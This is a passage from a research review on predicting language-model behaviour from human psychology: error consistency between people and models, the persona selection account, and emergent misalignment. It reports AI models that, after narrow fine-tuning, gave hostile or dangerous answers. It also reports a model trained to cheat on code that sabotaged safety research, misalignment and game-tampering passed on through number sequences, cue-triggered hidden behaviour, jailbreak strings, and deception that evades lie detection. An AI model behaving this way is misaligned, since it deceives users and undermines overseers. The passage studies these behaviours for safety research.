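Each difficult sentence had a plain version, and people did worse on the difficult one. Models of intermediate ability typically did too, while weak models did badly on both versions and the strongest did well on both. One type of difficult sentence used two similar nouns that readers confuse, as in "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain". Among Qwen models answering without step-by-step reasoning, those with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse on these sentences than on their plain versions, as people do, but the two smaller and two larger models did not.

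The people in this experiment saw each word for less than half a second, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer, whereas the models received the whole sentence. By Firestone's standard for fair comparisons, some of the difference in accuracy reflects these conditions.

Some of the human errors may be sensible inferences rather than mistakes. People gave the intended answer only 19.1% of the time on the plain versions of sentences like the one about the deer, compared with 13.3% on the difficult versions. Someone who reads that a deer ran into the woods while a man hunted will reasonably suppose that he was hunting the deer. A model's "yes" may likewise reflect what usually happens in such situations, rather than the difficulty with grammar that the sentence is meant to test.

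The seven structures ranked in nearly the same order of difficulty for people and the model o4-mini, with a correlation of 0.93. But the ranking uses only the average for each structure, so it does not show whether people and the model get the same sentences wrong.

### Measuring whether errors fall on the same items

To find that out, researchers compare answers item by item. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call the resulting measure error consistency. It shows how far two observers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists already used to measure agreement between people who rate the same material:

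κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two observers each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and they agree on 90 of them. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so

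κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Each observer makes ten errors, and five of these fall on the same questions. By chance they would share only one, which would give a kappa of 0. If they shared all ten, kappa would be 1.

Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a lorry count as agreeing. A gap in accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. If a person gets 60% of questions right and a model gets 95%, they can agree on at most 65% of questions, which happens when the person fails every question that the model fails. The agreement expected by chance is 59%, so kappa is at most 0.15. A low kappa between people and a much stronger model therefore does not show that the model's few errors are strange.

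Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people and a set of image networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. Kappa averaged 0.33 between two people, but only about 0.07 between a person and a typical network. It was 0.71 between that network and another that was modelled on the primate visual system. They conclude that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. They add that a high kappa would not have proved that the strategies were the same, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result.

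Vision models do not always show low consistency with people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports a test of how people and models group shapes. Kappa between two people averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59 against a panel of ten people, which the paper presents as evidence that they erred much as the most typical members of the panel did. This was a different task, so the result does not show that the gap on the texture pictures has closed.

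*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) provides the closest comparison for office work. People and models used the same keyword search to answer questions about 800 documents. People and Gemini 3 Pro both got about 82% right, but their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. People alone answered 54 questions correctly, and Gemini alone answered 53.

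The causes of the errors differed too. In 64% of the cases where only people failed, they had misunderstood a page they had found. Where only the model failed, it had misunderstood a page in 43% of cases and failed to find the right document in another 43%. People also got about half of the questions right after a single search, compared with about 12% for the model, which reached a similar final accuracy by searching more. Comparing only final accuracy would have missed these differences.

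### Similar failures in everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found much closer agreement. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes with a missing word and two options to fill it. In one scene, soup is on a table, a person called Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either "warmer" or "colder". The intended answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer". In other scenes, Ali turns round, which does not change what is to the north. Both people and models did worse when asked whether a painting was still to the north than when asked the same about a city.

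The problems fell into 11 categories, each with two formats, one asking for an outcome and the other for a cause. Across these 22 groups, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model gemma-4-12b favoured the right answer. Studdiford and Lupyan highlight this model because it fitted the human results best, so a forecaster should expect a correlation lower than 0.89 from a model chosen beforehand. The most accurate models resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people make. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, compared with 71% for people and 61% for gemma-4-12b.

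Carelessness does not explain the human errors. In a second experiment, 70 people later retried some of the problems they had missed, and people who had missed a problem the first time were much more likely to miss it again.

Studdiford and Lupyan then changed only one noun at a time. When the scene had coffee on the table, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, compared with fewer than 1% when it was stew. Gemma-4-12b's answers also changed with the noun, but across 96 of these scenes their correlation with people's answers was 0.40, less than half the correlation across categories. Some of the human answers may again be reasonable. A reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may assume that the detail matters, and stew belongs on a stove more obviously than coffee does.

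They also looked for the cause inside the model by switching off some of its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some heads respond mainly to content, such as whether the scene mentions a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to the relation that determines the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads made the model much less like people, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

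Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns in everyday reasoning. They have direct evidence of this in the model, because they intervened on its parts, but they infer the mechanism in people from similar behaviour. Critics of the human comparison make the same kind of inference when they conclude from different errors that the mechanisms differ. The sorting programs that Geirhos and his co-authors describe are a reason to be cautious about this inference.

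### Different kinds of forgetting

Predictions based on human behaviour can also fail because a model does not make an error that people make. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models on ten memory tasks. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model repeated twenty. The models had nearly perfect scores on all ten tasks.

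The researchers wanted models that forget as people do, for example to stand in for students in tests of teaching materials. Reminding the models that human memory is limited helped on only some tasks. The researchers also built a version that had to summarise what it read in four short notes, roughly the number of items people can hold in mind at once, and then answer from the notes alone. They compared the whole spread of people's scores with the spread of the models' scores, and the version with notes came considerably closer to people, especially on tasks like repeating digits.

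The wrong answers themselves were still unlike people's:

| | People | Model with a reminder | Model with four notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a digit is wrong if the one before it was wrong | 71% | 56% | 94% |
| Typical error of the model | – | One or two wrong digits in the middle of a complete list | The list breaks off early |

When the models with a reminder got a list wrong, 87% of their answers still had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. Both methods of making models forget could therefore produce a realistic score even when the mistakes were unlike people's. The score is based only on the longest list that someone repeats perfectly, so it doesn't reflect how they fail on longer lists.

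In a further experiment, 100 people read made-up biographies and answered questions from memory. The best model with notes correctly predicted which of two texts people would remember better less than 70% of the time; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Errors on abstract puzzles

The memory study compared a few features of each wrong answer. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the faulty rule behind each wrong answer to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

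Their method starts from a short program that carries out the correct rule:

1. A language model sees the program and someone's wrong answer, and proposes changes to a few lines that might produce that answer.
2. A computer runs each changed program on the new grid.
3. The researchers keep a program only if its output matches the wrong answer exactly.

For example, one puzzle asks the solver to colour the odd shape out red. A common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

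The method reproduced 49% of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of the errors of two reasoning models, one of which was run at three levels of effort. People and models both tended to use rules simpler than the correct one, and both often settled on a rule that explained only some of the examples. For both, the most frequent mistake was to rely on the wrong feature of the grid, like the position of a shape instead of its oddness. This mistake accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method reproduced.

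The table gives the models' results. Its last column shows how well a classifier could tell a model's errors from human errors on the same puzzle, using only the operations in the reconstructed programs. The figure is roughly the chance that the classifier, given one model error and one human error, correctly picks out the model's, so guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover three types of classifier.

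| Model | Puzzles solved | Errors from relying on the wrong feature | Telling its errors from people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 64% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 62% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 49% | 0.68–0.77 (with low effort) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 43% | 0.68–0.77 (with medium effort) |

People solved about 60% of the puzzles on the first attempt. Across all the models, the classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69, so human and machine errors differ measurably but overlap a great deal. For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, the classifiers did not reliably beat chance.

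People's errors also showed an order effect. When a person's faulty rule fitted only some of the examples, it fitted the first one or the first few in 41% of cases and the last ones in 17%. This suggests that people check the examples in order and stop early. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed a similar pattern, at 36% and 22%.

People and models often found different puzzles hard. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. This helps explain why the strongest models look more human here than in the studies of sentences and everyday scenes. Those studies mainly compared which problems people and models fail, whereas the classifiers compared what their errors look like on puzzles that both had failed.

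Three features of the method may make the errors seem more alike than they are. The reconstruction starts from the correct program and allows only a few changes, so it tends to miss errors that are far from any sensible rule, which are the most likely to be alien failures. The classifiers counted operations but ignored how the programs combined them, so a better classifier might separate the errors more easily. A language model also assigned each error to its category, and models can be poor judges of this. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people who labelled the causes of reasoning failures had a kappa of 0.66 with each other, but neither had a kappa above 0.09 with the model that had originally labelled them. That study used a different task and different models, but its result casts some doubt on the shares in the third column of the table. It doesn't cast doubt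 on the order effect or the classifiers' scores, which don't depend on the labels.

### Why likeness can disappear at a finer level

An average can match even when the things it averages do not. Suppose that the difficulty of each problem has two parts. One depends on the problem's category and is the same for people and a model. The other depends on details of the problem and is unrelated in the two. If the first part has variance C, the second has variance I, and each category contains n problems, then the correlation between people and the model is

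- C / (C + I) across single problems
- C / (C + I/n) across category averages.

With C = 1, I = 4 and n = 20, the correlation is 0.20 across problems and 0.83 across categories. Most of a problem's difficulty comes from details that people and the model do not share, but the effects of these details largely cancel out in the category averages. This would produce a drop like Gemma-4-12b's, from 0.89 to 0.40, although the 0.40 also comes from a new set of scenes.

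A language model that matches people's average answers may still fail to predict what a particular person will say. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines language models that stand in for people in surveys. Across 133 questions, the correlation between the model's average answers and people's was 0.77. But the model was least accurate about individuals on much the same questions as a method that predicts the average answer for everyone.

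Splitting an average by language can also reveal a difference. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of invented words, such as "sottle", in four languages. The models were about as accurate as people overall, but did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. The researchers attribute this to the amount of training text in each language, not the complexity of its grammar. Their test can barely separate the two explanations, because both predict the best accuracy in English, then Spanish, and differ only on the order of Catalan and Greek.

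The detail a forecast needs depends on its purpose. A firm that wants to know how many questions about its documents a model will get wrong could have predicted this correctly from the human accuracy of 82%. If the firm plans to have a person answer the same questions as a check, it also needs to know how often both will get the same question wrong. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports 82% accuracy for both and a kappa of 0.24. At those values, the person would correctly answer about 62% of the questions that the model gets wrong. The figure would be 82% if their errors were unrelated, and zero if both failed on exactly the same questions.

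## How assistants generalise from training, and the persona account

The studies of shared errors compare people and models on tasks that have a right answer, but developers also want to predict how an assistant will behave after further training, including in situations the training did not cover. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that human psychology is a good guide to this behaviour, because anyone who talks to an AI assistant is in effect talking to a human-like character. They work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

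### One character among many

To predict the next words of a novel or a forum argument, a model needs some representation of what the people in it want and believe. Marks and his co-authors infer that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then give the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training adjusts those lines, for instance by rewarding helpful ones. On the persona account, this refines the model's picture of the Assistant, but the model is still simulating a character, so a forecaster should ask what that character would do.

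Marks and colleagues describe post-training as an update on evidence. The pre-trained model starts with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. When training rewards a reply y to an input x, each hypothesis h gains or loses weight depending on how likely such a character would be to give that reply:

new weight of h ∝ old weight of h × P(y | x, h).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns 94% probability to the Assistant being competent and honest, 5% to it being careless and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose also that these characters would put a security hole into a program 1%, 20% and 60% of the time, respectively. One training example with such a hole raises the probability of a careless Assistant to 39% and that of a malicious one to 24%. A second raises the probability of a malicious Assistant to 63%.

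The characters a model takes on need not be human. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, so it probably came from what people have written about AI. A forecaster who considered only how a human employee would finish the sentence would not have predicted it.

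### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known evidence for the account comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with programming, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broadly harmful behaviour "emergent misalignment".

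The original experiment had two controls. One used the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly hostile on the standard test questions, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the hostility, and it mattered whether the user had asked for it. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages a program unasked is more likely than others to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and that training strengthens those traits in the Assistant.

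In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% for models trained on good advice from the same fields. Even the worst-affected model gave misaligned answers only about a third of the time, so it did not consistently behave like a villain.

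The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models, using a tool that splits a network's activity into features, many of which people can label. One feature in Gemma 3 27B activates on requests that the assistant become "evil" or "uncensored". When the researchers strengthened this feature in a well-behaved version of the model, 62% of its answers became misaligned. Weakening or strengthening other features reduced the share of misaligned answers from some misaligned models to about 1%, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In web text, the features that cause misalignment activate on stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned from text about bad characters.

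Training on those web pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same content did. Defenders of the persona account could reply that a villainous answer given by the Assistant is evidence about the Assistant, while a story about a villain is not. Vetter and colleagues can't confirm this, because the questions and answers differed from the web pages in wording as well as format.

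### Harmless examples that change the character

The persona account also covers training examples that contain nothing harmful. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example saying that the United States has 38 states. People who used those names mostly lived in that century, so the examples are evidence that the Assistant does too.

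The same group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples and gave only the 90 a distinctive format. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when a question asked for that format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. A person who read all 90 answers could work out that they describe Hitler, though no single answer identifies him.

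The persona account fits other examples less well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as liking solos on an out-of-tune recorder. This also produced some misaligned answers, while training on popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model "perceives" ill will in the odd tastes. Few people would make that inference, so a forecaster who asked what else is true of someone with bad taste in music would be unlikely to predict hostility to humanity.

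A sceptic could object that the account would have fitted the opposite result for insecure code just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the model had stayed friendly, defenders could have said that it had inferred carelessness. One answer is that the account predicts only that malicious replies become more common than before, and in the invented example above, carelessness and malice both gain weight. The objection is also weaker for the bird names, since nobody would expect them to make a 21st-century speaker more likely.

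Still, the objection exposes a gap in the persona account. If Bayes' rule applied exactly, hundreds of examples would shift almost all the probability to whichever character made the training replies most likely, even if that character was rare at the start. Real models, however, give misaligned answers a fifth or a third of the time. The account predicts the direction of a change, but predicting its size, or which of several fitting characters will dominate, would require measuring the probabilities beforehand.

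### Asking for the bad behaviour

Tan and colleagues turned the "legitimate purpose" control into a general technique, inoculation prompting. They add a sentence asking for the unwanted trait before each training conversation, then remove it after training. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capitals. When the added sentence was "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often in capitals.

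For insecure code, the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A more specific sentence about subtle errors in code also worked. A placebo with very similar wording that did not mention errors did not work, so the meaning of the sentence matters.

A short version of Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. That desire disappeared when the developers explicitly requested the cheating during training, which meant the cheating was no longer a sign of malice. The post compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

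Tan and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which does not require the model to adopt a character. Training changes a model more when the model gives the text a lower probability. It pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If p is 0.02, the push is 0.98. If an added sentence raises p to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, so there is less change to carry over to other situations.

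To test this, they first taught a small model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these invented facts worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the fact. This result fits the surprise explanation and the persona account equally well, because the name has to imply the trait before it can either make the behaviour less surprising or excuse it.

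### Behaviour that returns with a cue

Later tests show that removing misalignment from ordinary conversations does not always remove it from the model. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the standard questions with details that resembled the training examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
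| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fishing |

In the second row, the cue was only an instruction to format the answer like Python code. The effect in the first row was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

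Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is the same in every context, so their account allows for a character that changes with a cue. It is harder to explain which cues work. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when no sentence was added. When the inoculation sentence was restored, those models called themselves Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. But the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although an actor who understood that instruction would not respond by playing Hitler.

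The results also varied between models trained with different random seeds but otherwise identically. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A forecaster who knew the training examples and reasoned about the character would have made the same prediction for all these models.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) predicts which prompts will bring back a suppressed behaviour by comparing the model's internal state just before it answers with its state under the original inoculation sentence. The more similar the states, the more of the behaviour returns, and this similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than comparing the texts alone. Unlike a psychological forecast, which needs only the words of the prompt, this method requires access to the network.

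### Whether there is one misaligned character

If training selects a malicious character, that character should describe itself as malicious or lie about it consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI. The second column below gives the share of questions for which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

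| Training data | Harmful answers | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Harmful security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Harmful legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. People also do harm and deny it, but nothing in human psychology explains why training on bad medical advice should produce a model that admits to being harmful, while training on bad legal advice produces one that denies it. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new persona will be.

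Training may also damage a model's ability to portray characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful data answered questionnaires in the role of various characters. They chose extreme ratings more often than before the fine-tuning, and answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role. In one large model, the internal representations of different characters also varied along fewer dimensions. The paper presents this collapse as one aspect of emergent misalignment, so it may occur alongside the selection of a worse character.

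### Predicting the spread from a fitted line

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast emergent misalignment with a statistical rule. They trained five models to give unsafe answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe answers on that subject (p) and on another, such as home repairs (q). Across models and training settings, the two rates fell close to a line:

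Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. If its medical rate rose to 84%, the other would rise to 50%.

For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, the line explained about 90% or more of the variation. Fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth was a harder test. In that test, the line typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

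The fitted line also depends on which part of the network the training changes. For all ten pairs of subjects, the slope β for unsafe answers was lower when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three. A model could thus learn to give the unsafe medical advice while giving fewer unsafe answers on other subjects. The training examples were the same in both cases, so they suggest the same sort of person. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the trait spread almost fully to other subjects. The persona account predicts that traits will spread, but predicting how far requires the fitted line and the details of the training.

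### Mistakes that no character would make

Marks and colleagues discuss, as complicating evidence, several behaviours that seem to conflict with their account. Language models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 despite being good at advanced mathematics, and have miscounted the letters in common words. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. People do not often contradict themselves like this over a simple fact.

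The third kind of evidence concerns safety. Researchers have found meaningless strings of characters that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Ordinary persuasion can also work on models, which is consistent with a human-like character, but reading gibberish doesn't make a person more willing to help with a crime.

Proponents of the persona account reply that the character is human-like but the model renders it badly. They compare this to a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong. Or the author may not know the right temperature, in which case the mistake is evidence only of the author's limits. The line would count against the persona account only if it served some other purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers.

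Proponents of the persona account put most strange mistakes down to the model's limits. They think that in the arithmetic case the model has conflicting evidence about the Assistant, who is knowledgeable but tends to answer "no" to simple questions that might be tricks. The model's portrayal may then be incoherent, like the performance of an actor given contradictory stage directions. They think the meaningless strings exploit faults in the model that corrupt its portrayal, much as an author can change how a character behaves by making them drunk.

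### Testing the reply

As it stands, this reply can explain away almost any alien failure after the fact, because one can always say that the model was trying to portray a sensible person and failed. It becomes testable only if someone can identify the limitation that caused the failure from evidence other than the failure itself.

Two predictions would help test whether a failure comes from a limitation of the model rather than from the character it is portraying. The first is that the failure should appear whichever character the model portrays. If a model can't compare decimals, a mathematics teacher in one of its stories should also say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. If the teacher gets it right and the Assistant doesn't, the model has the ability and something else must explain the error. The second is that repairing the limitation should restore the character's normal behaviour. The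 glitch-token study by Tang, Qi and colleagues is an example. The fault was in how the models received the text, which researchers can check independently, and most of the unsafe answers disappeared once the harmful requests were split into better tokens.

Letter-counting supports the reply less clearly. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model probably lacks the correct count of r's in "strawberry", but Datta and colleagues could usually read the right count from a model's internal state even when its answer was wrong. That is still a failure of execution, but not the kind proposed in the reply. An explanation compatible with either result gains little support from them.

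Marks and colleagues have no comparable repair to cite for the meaningless strings. Their hypothesis would be more plausible if the same strings also distorted characters who had no reason to refuse anything, and less plausible if the strings affected only the Assistant's refusals.

Even if the reply is right, it limits what the account can predict. Marks and colleagues say they expect an assistant to have human-like intentions but to carry them out only as well as the model's abilities allow. A forecaster who accepts this can use human psychology to predict what an assistant will try to do, but not which strange errors it will make. Dangerous instructions put a user at much the same risk even if the character behind them was harmless and the model portrayed it badly.

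### Behaviour outside the Assistant's lines

An error that served the model's own aim would be stronger evidence against the persona account than any clumsy mistake. In one relevant experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who is tossing a coin to decide whether to ask for help with a harmless probability problem or with poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to complete it. It wrote "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave each side about an even chance across 50 versions of the message.

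The words are the user's, so a model that only simulated the people in the dialogue should have treated the coin as fair. Marks and colleagues conclude that post-trained models are not pure predictors of text. They see several possible explanations, including that the model itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's and that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. They do not think there is enough evidence yet to choose between them.

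They also describe how an assistant could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020, and training rewards it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be honest, so someone looking for signs of lying in the character would find none.

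Some critics question what a persona is. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that everyday psychology predicts these systems well, but holds that personas are fictional characters the model generates. It argues against the view that the model really has the character's mental states, and finds conceptual problems in the view that the model simulates them. All three views can lead to the same forecasts, so a forecaster doesn't need to choose among them.

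*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* disputes the role-play picture. It discusses an exchange between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey over whether a model does anything different when it portrays the Assistant than when it portrays John F. Kennedy. Post-training might set the Assistant apart from other roles, but Lindsey considers this an empirical question and thinks much of the evidence suggests it does not. Some of that evidence comes from *Whether, Not Which* (2026), which found that models represent emotions in text equally well before and after they learn to follow instructions. This supports the claim that post-training reuses what pre-training taught, but it does not show that the model uses these representations only to portray characters.

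### Traits that pass through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found a kind of learning that is much harder to explain by character, which they called subliminal learning when they described it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. A "teacher", GPT-4.1 instructed to love owls, produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on them. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favourite. Numbers from a misaligned teacher also made students misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

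Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that some meaningful references to the trait may have got through the filter. Cloud replies, in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, that even the model that produced the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. It is also unclear whether the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the earlier studies used teachers that liked the thing in question, so a student might pick up only the concept of an owl and mention owls more often for that reason.

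The transfer was much stronger when teacher and student started from the same model, and a short calculation shows why that helps. Let θ₀ be the weights they share, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

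Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, whatever the inputs are about, so when the student imitates the teacher on numbers, its weights move towards the teacher's overall, or at worst not away from them. The result doesn't predict how strongly a particular trait will appear. It also doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights, because its slopes are different and Δ no longer describes the gap between the two models.

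*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning can occur without a shared starting point, although transfer is far weaker. Other papers, including *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), concluded that a shared starting point is necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo used versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million weights, that differ in random starting weights, the order of pre-training data, or both. They counted a student as a success if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

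| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

They also counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences. They then took sequences from a model without the preference and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. In Pythia, training on these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer, which means much of the signal came from a teacher with a favourite animal using some numbers more than others. In the OLMo models they tested, it produced only 5% to 36%.

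A person who studied such a list would not learn to love owls from it, and a forecaster could not sensibly say what sort of character would write these numbers. The formula for updating on evidence can still apply. The same model gives numbers slightly different probabilities when it is instructed to love owls, so P(y | x, h) differs between an Assistant who loves owls and one who does not. These small differences add up over thousands of numbers. Tan and colleagues have early evidence that inoculation weakens the transfer, which fits this reading, because a sentence that already attributes the trait to the Assistant leaves less to infer. The account survives in this form, but a forecaster can learn what a list of numbers implies about a character only from the network's own probabilities, not from human psychology.

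Other transfers do not fit even this version. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a teacher model a randomly generated function that turns four whole numbers into four others. They then trained a student model on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its answers to everyday requests, after removing all digits and anything related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best straight-line formula. The function transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. A student that saw only the teacher's chosen words learned to answer with four numbers but did not learn to predict the correct ones.

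The researchers had just invented the function, so no character in the pre-training text could have known it, and post-training can't have selected the skill from existing personas. Marks and colleagues say that in ordinary training, the model learns that the Assistant has a new skill. But the student's training data contained nothing about the skill, and the shared starting weights explain the transfer without referring to a character.

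In the same study, a teacher model also passed on a disposition to cheat. The teacher played chess against a strong program and tried to win by tampering with the game. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of their own games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers without this disposition. A developer who checked the number sequences for signs of dishonesty would have found none.

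## How much a strange failure counts against the human comparison

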